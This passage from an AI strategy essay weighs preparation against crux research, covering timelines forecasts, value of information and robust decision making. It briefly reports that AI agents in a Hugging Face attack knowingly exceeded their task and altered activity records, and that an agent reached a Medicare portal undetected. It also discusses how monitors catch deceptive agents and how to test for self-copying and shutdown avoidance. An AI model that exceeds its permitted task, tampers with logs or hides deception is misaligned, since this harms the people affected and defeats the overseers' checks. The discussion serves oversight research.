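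Strauss and colleagues put more weight on closed data. AI companies hold the conversation logs, incident reports and internal test results needed to study AI in use. Even Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people using the Claude app but not businesses that build on the model. Documentation for agents is also sparse. Lawfare reports that fewer than 20 percent of agent developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10 percent reported an outside safety evaluation.

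High-stakes uses of AI make up a slightly smaller share of companies' papers than of universities', even though companies have better access to data. Willingness to publish therefore matters as well as access. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to see commercial risks have financial reasons to play them down. Companies may also be studying these risks privately, in which case some of the apparent shortage of research reflects secrecy.

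Universities are also biased towards work that they can publish. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits academics because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. A reliable way for a government agency to reach an AI company at the weekend would be very useful, but setting one up wouldn't count towards a doctorate.

Some people also neglect preparation because they expect others to do it. The British summit's organisers said present harms were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by national ones, which is sensible if those processes work. Markets supply some of what is needed, since investors are funding AI security startups, but no startup can easily charge for an incident report that everyone can read. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, the security company that helped run the priority exercise, describes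 shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices as the most cost-effective work, and says the field lacks such common tools.

A lack of good projects is the least convincing explanation, at least for technical work. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate areas for tractability, meaning what $10 million could achieve. Monitoring agents scored 4.22 out of 5 and multi-agent evaluations 4.14. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own subjects, but the respondents gave controlling access to AI systems 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability. Some security gaps may persist because closing them takes larger and longer programmes, but that doesn't explain the shortage of monitoring.

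### The complaint that short timelines are neglected

Ord believes that people already working on the transition to advanced AI are hedging strongly against its early arrival. Michael Dickens, referring to an earlier essay of his, replied that they are not. He wrote that many people study problems other than alignment as though timelines were long, and that their strategy will fail if timelines are short.

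In that essay, Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people intended. They include misuse, the welfare of AI systems, mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human control over society. Researchers typically respond by writing an agenda and looking for funding. Dickens thinks this won't work if transformative AI arrives within a decade, because some of these problems resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and failure on any one of them could be catastrophic. The retitled version, *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, considers four alternatives:

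- studying which research would help with all the problems at once
- pausing frontier AI development
- building human-level AI first and using it to solve the problems
- steering a superintelligent system towards solving them itself

Dickens prefers a pause, while doubting that one is achievable.

The argument is strong against slow research but weak against most of the preparation discussed here. If there is a 30 percent chance that transformative AI is more than ten years away, a research programme that needs ten years to produce results has at least a 70 percent chance of finishing too late. But a company could set up a channel for incident reports in six months, and it would be useful under almost any forecast. Several of the problems on Dickens's list also look more like matters of law and politics than unsolved philosophy, as one reader objected. Dickens's remark that almost no research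 reports ask what to do if timelines are short is an impression, not backed by a count.

Even so, Dickens has found a real case of the pattern seen in technical agendas. A ten-year research programme is a bet on long timelines whether or not its designers discuss them. Critics can therefore be right both that the field talks obsessively about timelines and that its project plans ignore short ones. Whether short timelines deserve extra effort is a separate question that depends on leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if a given future comes about.

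### When one kind of work helps the other

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI usually reinforces concern about others. Monitoring is the clearest practical example. OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack helped reconstruct what happened, and they also provided direct evidence about misalignment that was available nowhere else, by showing that some agents had knowingly gone beyond their task.

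Scale makes such evidence more valuable. If a tester watches n independent sessions and sees no deception, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of deception is about 3/n. A laboratory test of 1,000 sessions can therefore rule out only rates above 0.3 percent. Ten million monitored sessions could rule out anything above 3 in 10 million. But a monitor that catches only a fraction c of deceptive acts gives a limit of about

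3 / (c × n)

and if c is one in ten, the limit rises to 3 in a million. The trouble is that c is hardest to estimate for exactly the agents that matter most, those that are good at hiding. Deployed monitoring can measure clumsy deception very well. To learn about skilful deception, researchers still need laboratory work in which they know what the model is hiding, and that work in turn tells the people running monitors what to look for.

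Reducing ordinary harm may also reduce the chance of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could magnify other existential risks. The paper describes how this could happen, which shows how preparation could help with larger dangers, but it does not estimate the size of these effects.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

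| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Crux work takes the money | Funders reject good preparation proposals in favour of crux projects they rated no higher |
| Crux work takes the people | Newcomers who chose crux work name preparation as their second choice |
| Narrow threat models | Teams that widen their list of threats start running different experiments |
| Company incentives | Companies hold studies of deployed agents that they chose not to publish |
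| Closed data | Outside research on deployed agents grows quickly once researchers get access to logs |
| Publishable problems | Academics take up preparation when employers reward tools and standards as well as papers |
| Few tractable projects | Well-funded preparation projects fail more often than other safety projects |

Funders already hold some of this information. Their rejected applications would be especially useful, because published grants show only which projects were funded. Fellowship programmes could ask applicants what they would do if their first choice were unavailable, which is about as close as anyone can get to observing P₀. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers structured access to logs from deployed systems, with legal protection for companies that provide it. If some companies gave access before others, researchers could compare what happened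 next at each.

Sudden changes in funding would help too. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. The collapse had nothing to do with the merits of the research, so we could learn something about other donors' priorities from which projects they chose to rescue. A simpler check is to look at the $10 million call for multi-agent research that closed in August 2026. The field was short of money for this kind of preparation if the funders turned away many good proposals, and short of people ready to do the work if they struggled to find enough good ones.

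## When is it worth trying to settle a crux first?

Even if work on cruxes has taken little away from preparation, a strategist with a free month still has to choose between the two. It is worth spending the month on a crux if a wrong answer would make other people's work useless or harmful, and if there is a fair chance of finding the right answer in that time.

### Answers that can reverse a plan

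In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) describes crucial considerations as ideas or facts that would overturn someone's conclusions about where to direct their effort, whereas ordinary considerations would call only for a small correction. He gives the example of a hiker with a map and compass who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to pour away to save weight. The hiker then notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere.

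A crucial consideration can show that a plan does harm. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of adding 5 units of value and a 40 percent chance of destroying 5, so its expected value is 1. If someone could find out beforehand which it would do, and drop the project if it was harmful, the expected value would rise to 3. Running the project more efficiently is no substitute for finding out, because efficiency makes a harmful project more harmful. Most cruxes matter less than this, because the second-best action may be almost as good as the best.

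Bostrom suggests asking whether we want more or less of something before asking how to influence it. His best guess in 2014 was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because faster chips would bring AI sooner, leave less time to prepare, and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. By this reasoning, a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for a computer science department might make the world slightly worse by speeding up AI. He didn't consider the argument conclusive, since some other technology might threaten humanity first.

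His longer examples make the case for settling cruxes look weaker. One is about whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so fund it.
2. It could also produce terrible weapons, so don't.
3. Someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first, so fund it.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so don't.
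5. Nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and an early start makes for a longer project, so fund it now.
6. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could remove the danger if it came first, so oppose the funding.
7. Opposition would alienate the scientists whose help is needed, so work with them instead.

Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder, and sees no reason to think that it stops at the last step anyone has thought of. Suppose k further considerations remain undiscovered and each has an independent chance f of reversing the conclusion. Today's conclusion is right if the number of reversals is even, which has probability

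(1 + (1 − 2f)^k) / 2

If three considerations are still to come and each has a 10 percent chance of reversing the conclusion, today's conclusion has a 76 percent chance of being right. If each has a 30 percent chance, that falls to 53 percent, and a strategist who spent a year reaching the conclusion would have done barely better than guessing.

Bostrom's advice for people in this position includes funding more analysis and changing their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to justify. He warns most of all against hasty, irreversible actions. Whether an action can be undone is a useful guide to which questions need an early answer. A company can't recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it, so it should settle questions about the model's dangers before release. It can abandon a system for logging agents' activity at any time, so it has much less reason to wait before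 building one.

### Handing later problems to AI

One crux could make almost all other preparation unnecessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common view among people who expect superintelligence: either humanity fails to align it and permanently loses control, or humanity succeeds and uses the aligned AI to solve every other problem. Anyone who accepts this view should put all their effort into alignment. Writing liability rules for AI agents, for example, would waste scarce time if aligned AI will soon be able to write them better than any human lawyer could.

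MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face a rapid series of important decisions that are hard to reverse, about matters such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They discuss three reasons not to leave all of these to a future AI:

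- Some challenges arise before aligned superintelligence exists.
- Some opportunities to deal with a challenge close early. For example, rivals may find it easier to agree on sharing power before they know which of them will have it.
- Earlier work can affect when people get superintelligent help and how they use it.

Handing a problem over to AI works only if researchers solve alignment, the problem can wait, and the people who control the AI use it on that problem. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 percent. So even someone fairly optimistic about alignment has reason to start on other problems now.

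The argument for handing problems over to an aligned superintelligence is a particularly weak reason not to prepare for AI agents. Agents attacked Hugging Face before any such system existed to investigate them. Monitoring and reliable records would also help people judge whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to be given the other problems. The argument is more persuasive for problems that will still be open, and no harder to fix, once an aligned superintelligence exists.

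### What an answer is worth

Value of information makes the choice between studying and acting more precise. It is the expected result when one chooses after learning something, minus the best expected result one can get by choosing now. If V(a) is the result of action a, and s is what one learns, then

value of information = E[ maxₐ E(V(a) | s) ] − maxₐ E(V(a))

In an invented example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a funder must choose one of three plans.

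| Plan | Result if fast | Result if slow | Expected result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, designed for fast progress | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| S, designed for slow progress | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| R, reasonable in both cases | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Without more information, R is the best choice at 6.5. A funder who could learn the truth would choose F half the time and get 10, and S half the time and get 9. The average is 9.5, so perfect knowledge is worth 3.

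Real forecasts are imperfect, so suppose a forecaster is right 70 percent of the time whichever future is coming. After a forecast of fast progress, F has an expected result of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is better than R's 6.7. After a forecast of slow progress, S has 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, which is better than R's 6.3. The two forecasts are equally likely, so following the forecast gives an average of 7.1, which is 0.6 more than choosing R without one.

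| Accuracy of forecast | Choice after "fast" | Choice after "slow" | Expected result | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | R | R | 6.5 | 0 |
| 60% | F | R | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 70% | F | S | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| 90% | F | S | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| 100% | F | S | 9.5 | 3 |

A forecast that is right 55 percent of the time is better than guessing, but it doesn't help here because R is the best plan whatever the forecaster predicts. To be useful, the forecast would have to be right more than about 57 percent of the time. People can therefore learn something true about a crux without it helping them choose a plan.

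Delay means a forecast has to be even more accurate to be useful. If waiting for the 70 percent forecast reduces the result by a tenth, the funder can expect 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, which is slightly worse than choosing R immediately. With that loss, a forecast has to be right about 72 percent of the time to be worth waiting for. Perfect knowledge would still be worth waiting for, since the funder could expect 8.55 even after the delay.

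Forecasting looks more worthwhile if most people don't have to wait for it. If we could get the 70 percent forecast without delay by giving up 3 percent of the result, roughly the share of the field who are full-time forecasters, the expected result would be about 6.9, well above 6.5. One published forecast can also inform many decisions. This supports having a few dozen professional forecasters, but not having a thousand people delay their projects until the forecasters agree.

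The value of a forecast also depends on what people already believe. A funder who is 90 percent sure of fast progress will choose F. A 70 percent accurate forecast of slow progress would lower that confidence only to 79 percent, and F would still be the best plan, so the forecast is worth nothing to this funder, compared with 0.6 to an undecided one. Timelines research is therefore most useful to people who are undecided and have very different plans for each case.

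All these calculations assume that the funder can put a probability on fast progress. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness. Its example is a die with one face that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving a single number would hide how little we know about the die.

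The objection is fair, but the calculation is still useful. If the chance of fast progress could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, perfect knowledge is worth between 1.5 and 3 in the example. A funder could then reject a study that cost 4 and approve one that cost 1, provided it would settle the question.

### How much can near-term evidence settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, has studied how well cruxes work in practice. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were experts concerned about the risk, and the other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The institute published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger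 and colleagues.

The participants had eight weeks to read, talk and look for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the fall wasn't mainly due to the sceptics' arguments.

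One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

We should expect small numbers here for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent and has found a good crux. The answer has a 20 percent chance of lowering their estimate to 6.2 percent and an 80 percent chance of raising it to 29.7 percent, so the average is still 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an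 adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly argues that if one question could be expected to close a large gap between two groups, they would already disagree less.

Rosenberg and colleagues also use "value of information", but they mean how much an answer would change a belief, which doesn't always change a decision. Suppose the person in their example would keep funding a safety project unless their estimate of the risk fell below 5 percent. One answer would lower that estimate by almost 19 points, but they would still fund the project. One participant thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying and a 25 percent chance. For that participant, the probability the two groups debated for eight weeks was not a crux for policy.

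A small change in belief can also matter a great deal if two plans are almost equally good. So even though the study shows that settling a question that divides the field probably won't unite it, cruxes may still be useful for decisions. The study didn't test this, since nobody asked the participants to choose between projects.

The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Although people often discuss near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, these were weak cruxes for both groups. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 405 years apart (2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the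 sceptics), and no observation before 2030 is likely to close that gap.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how open to evidence the whole field is. In the larger tournament, though, four months of discussion also didn't change the views of specialists or superforecasters much, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

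The Forecasting Research Institute has since started following the same people over time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round of questions to its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the first time, panellists updated their answers to a question from the first round, which was held in summer 2025. Asking people the same question again is a better way to learn whether evidence changes their minds than asking them to imagine how they would react to it.

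### What the timeline revisions of 2026 changed

The AI Futures Project has published its reasoning about timelines in unusual detail, so its revisions are a good test of how long an answer to this crux lasts. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in compute and staff.

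The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August left its forecasters "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, that is, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the most aggressive, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

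The main new evidence was METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI's contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

When something that unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new speedup, the median was February 2027. These dates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods extrapolate the same recent acceleration, so they could all be wrong together.

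The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes the worry as a potential runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year, although she had not seen METR's unredacted report.

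Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings, then decided people were reacting too strongly. His best objection is that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Sceptics of short timelines often accept that AI will automate this research, but doubt that the resulting systems will quickly become superhuman at everything, partly because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR's evidence isn't relevant to that doubt. He also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

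Planners can't reliably correct forecasts of AI progress by moving them all earlier, because forecasters err in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most and experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but overestimated scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent when the result was 81. Moving the SWE-bench forecast earlier would have increased its error.

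A two-year change in a forecast doesn't necessarily mean everyone should change their plans. For example, three projects could have started in January 2026, each useful only if it finishes before AI automates AI research.

| Project | Finishes | In time if the date is early 2029? | In time if the date is mid-2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting channel | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Two-year research programme | End of 2027 | Yes | No |
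| Five-year doctorate | End of 2030 | No | No |

The revision matters only for the research programme. The people setting up the reporting channel could have ignored timelines all year, and so could the doctoral student, who would finish too late on either date. However, a student who thought 2035 was reasonably likely would need to consider the whole probability distribution. The date also matters less for the many projects that remain useful after the deadline. Timelines are a crux for work that takes one to three years, which includes a lot of technical research.

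### Does effort go further if AI arrives soon?

Some strategists would focus on short timelines even if they thought them unlikely, because they expect their work to have more effect if timelines are short. If AI automates its own research next year, few people will be ready and the risk of AI systems taking control from humans will be higher, so each additional person might make more difference.

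Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but argues that they leave out a lot. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates allow more time to recruit, save and learn. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by about 10 to 25 percent a year. Nine more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But governments and other donors would probably become more active too, which would leave fewer great opportunities for the larger community.

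Forethought also considers how good the future would be if AI never took over. If Δp is the reduction in takeover risk that someone achieves, and V is the value of a future without takeover, the benefit is

Δp × V

If someone improves a future without AI takeover by ΔV, for instance by preventing a coup, the expected benefit is ΔV multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Two of the note's writers separately estimated V, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. Each multiplied four probabilities:

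- avoiding extreme concentration of power
- avoiding other catastrophes
- having enough people with good values in positions of influence
- avoiding later failures of moral reflection and cooperation

The first writer's figures for 2027 were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

| AI research fully automated by | First estimate of V | Second estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
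| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first writer's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still best. All these values are far below 1, so both writers reject the idea that aligned AI would take care of everything else.

According to these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29 or 54 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Someone who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. It is less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover to focus on later dates, such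 as 2045.

The advice for different groups is more useful than the numbers. The writers admit that if they had made their estimates on a different day, the future could easily have looked best with short timelines. Much of the difference between short and long timelines comes from their assumptions about China. They expect it to have more influence if timelines are longer, and to be more prone to extreme concentration of power. Settling the leverage question therefore depends on several further cruxes, much as in Bostrom's ladders.

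Forethought's comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so the November revisions could change which date deserves priority. If someone could reduce takeover risk by the same amount in either case, short timelines would deserve priority if they were at least 1.29 times as likely as the 2035 case by the first estimate, or 1.54 times by the second. A strategist who gave 20 percent to 2027 and 40 percent to around 2035 would have concentrated on 2035. After changing those figures to 55 and 20 percent, the same strategist should switch to 2027. With 40 and 30 percent, the ratio is 1.33, so short timelines deserve priority by the first estimate but not by the second.

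In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it bets everything on 2027 and has no fallback. He also hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year, so he concludes that humanity needs more time.

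Lifland and colleagues likewise call for developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and for an international agreement to follow. Their forecasts assume no such slowdown. People therefore have some choice over the timeline, and effort spent predicting it leaves less for changing it.

Forethought estimates that the future is more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a late date would suggest that AI is hard to improve, which would also make takeoff slower. A pause wouldn't make AI any harder to improve, and chips could accumulate during it, so progress might be very fast once it ended. The estimates therefore support a delay less than they might seem to, and the benefit of a pause would depend more on what people did with the extra time. Deciding whether to support one also requires less precise dates than the forecasters are aiming for, because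 a 30 percent chance of losing control in 2027 could well justify the same pause as a 60 percent chance.

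## When is a plan that works in many futures the better choice?

Strategists sometimes have to act before they can settle a crux. A plan that works acceptably in many futures is usually the better choice when people who disagree about the future must share one plan, as members of a legislature must. It is less attractive to someone who has good reasons to be confident about which future is coming, and a compromise that does poorly in every future is a bad choice.

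### When people can't agree on the odds

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term deep uncertainty for decisions in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, one or more of the following:

- which model describes how the important factors interact
- how likely each value of the uncertain quantities is
- how good or bad the possible outcomes would be

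A bet on roulette is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone can work out the odds. Arguments about AI often involve all three kinds of disagreement, about probabilities, models and values. After eight weeks in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics and the concerned participants still gave estimates of the risk of catastrophe that differed by more than a factor of 100. People who expect automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence use a different model of progress from people who think a lack of data from other fields will slow it down. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will judge outcomes differently from someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent.

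One response is to use the most plausible probabilities anyway and choose the plan with the best expected result. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. *How to think about an uncertain future* similarly criticizes longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, for relying too much on expected-value calculations, though it accepts them for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them.

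Lempert and colleagues also worry that parties who rely on such calculations may never agree on the assumptions, or may agree on a plan that fails at the first surprise.

### Propose a plan, then try to break it

Robust decision making is the method Lempert and colleagues developed for these situations. Instead of predicting the future and planning for it, the participants look for actions today that would hold up in many futures. The work goes roughly as follows:

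1. The participants list the actions available, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways these might interact, and the standards by which each participant would judge the outcome.
2. They propose several plans.
3. A computer runs the plans through a large set of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions of them.
4. Analysts search for futures in which the most promising plan does badly by anyone's standards.
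5. The participants revise the plan, or propose a new one, and test again.
6. When they run out of improvements, they describe the futures in which the plan still fails, so that whoever adopts it knows what they are betting against.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and environmental damage over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tried, from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust. They then tried setting ten-year environmental milestones and adjusting policy every year to reach them. The version they settled on did not require policymakers to reach a milestone if it cost too much. It did well in a wide range of futures, judged by four sets of values. Colleagues standing in for the interested parties then invented surprises to test it further, and a few futures remained in which the plan was inadequate.

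Anyone can try a small version by hand. Suppose a proposed law requires AI developers to tell victims about a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. If a developer notices the breach after 5 days, the victim hears within 8 days of the breach. But the rule fails when developers are slow to notice. OpenAI took about 58 days to notice its model's access to the Australian Medicare portal, and with that delay the victim would wait up to 61 days.

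A revised rule might also require developers to review their agents' activity records every week, so that victims learn of a breach within about 10 days. That version fails if agents alter the records, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. A third version would require developers to store the records where agents can't reach them. Legislators can make these improvements without estimating any probabilities, but they should know when they vote that the third version still fails if reviewers overlook the breach.

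The method can also show which cruxes matter. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. A search algorithm chose 1,611 sets of values for the uncertain quantities to represent a much larger number of possible sets. Adding subsidies could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

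Robalino and Lempert then worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination was better if severe climate damage and these departures from standard economics were both at least moderately likely. Testing for robustness had thus reduced a broad argument about the future to a fairly narrow crux, which a policymaker could judge without a precise forecast.

### Choosing the smallest possible regret

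To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan would have yielded there. For plan a in future q,

regret(a, q) = max_b V(b, q) − V(a, q)

where b stands for each available plan in turn. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the earlier example of a funder facing fast or slow AI progress, plan F yielded 10 or 2, plan S yielded 1 or 9, and plan R yielded 7 or 6.

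| Plan | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, designed for fast progress | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| S, designed for slow progress | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| R, reasonable in both cases | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose plan F is designed for fast AI progress, plan S for slow progress, and plan R to work in both cases. If fast progress has probability p, the expected results are 2 + 8p for F, 9 − 8p for S and 6 + p for R. R has the best worst case, at 6 compared with 2 for F and 1 for S, but it has the highest expected result only when p is between 1/3 and 4/7. A funder with no idea what p is might still choose R, because it never falls more than 3 short of the best plan.

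But minimax regret is very sensitive to the list of futures. Suppose someone adds a third future in which a court strikes down a law that R depends on. R then yields nothing, while F and S each yield 8.

| Plan | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if the court intervenes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| S | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

F is now the better choice under the rule, although nobody has learned anything new about fast or slow progress. The rule also leaves out how likely the court is to intervene. If the chance of intervention is 1 percent and the other two futures are equally likely, R still has the better expected result, at 6.4 against 6.0 for F. F has the better expected result only if the chance is above about 6 percent.

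Adding a plan that nobody chooses can also change which plan the rule recommends. In the example with two futures, adding a gamble that yields −4 if progress is fast and 16 if it is slow raises the best possible result under slow progress to 16. R's largest regret then rises to 10, while S's stays at 9. The gamble's largest regret is 14, so the rule now recommends S.

Lempert and colleagues know about these faults, some of which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1954. They add that participants in a group can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures, and that one person's view counts as much as a view held by a hundred. They therefore use regret mainly to search for weaknesses, and look for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures. The participants still have to judge how much the remaining weaknesses matter.

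### Which futures to include

Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include too many futures rather than too few, because participants can examine and remove an implausible future that affects the choice, but may never discover that they left out an important one. This advice is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it would be dangerous under strict minimax regret, where one far-fetched future could determine the choice before anyone had examined it.

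The funder could instead count the futures in which each plan does well enough, which Mogensen and Thorstad call robust satisficing. If the funder considers 5 good enough, R passes in both of the original futures, while F and S pass in one each. With the court case included, each plan passes in two of the three futures, so they tie. If the standard is 8, R never passes. The funder has to choose the standard, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how to do so.

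Counting futures can also introduce unnoticed assumptions about probability. Suppose an analyst divides slow progress into nine versions but treats fast progress as a single future. S then passes in nine futures out of ten, much as if the analyst had assumed that slow progress was 90 percent likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply to the objection that counting possibilities means assigning each one a chance of being true. The reply applies when analysts count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence supports no single estimate, then none of them is the true one, and analysts can count them without assigning each a chance of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

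The defence of satisficing, which compares it to approval voting, is more successful. In approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If a second version of the subsidy appears on the ballot, the majority may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins under ordinary voting. Approval voting avoids this because most people who like one subsidy would approve of the other. Similarly, several similar plans for AI agents shouldn't all lose merely because they split first place.

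Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that robust decision making has no long-run track record. Researchers have studied how decision-makers use its tools and what they think of them, but nobody can yet see how a plan for the next century turns out. This matters less for AI preparation over two or three years, because people could compare the results with those of ordinary planning fairly soon.

In practice it seems best to leave probabilities until the end, as Lempert and colleagues suggest, and then ask how different they would have to be to change the choice. The funder who prefers R can say that it's the right plan if the probability of fast progress is between 33 and 57 percent, so that anyone who disagrees knows which claim to dispute.

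### Resilience and "no regret" policies

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that work in many futures because two camps disagree about where AI is heading. One expects AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and the other expects superintelligence that people may be unable to control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will soon settle the dispute, and they don't think policymakers can simply compromise. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which is the main worry of the camp that expects gradual change. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

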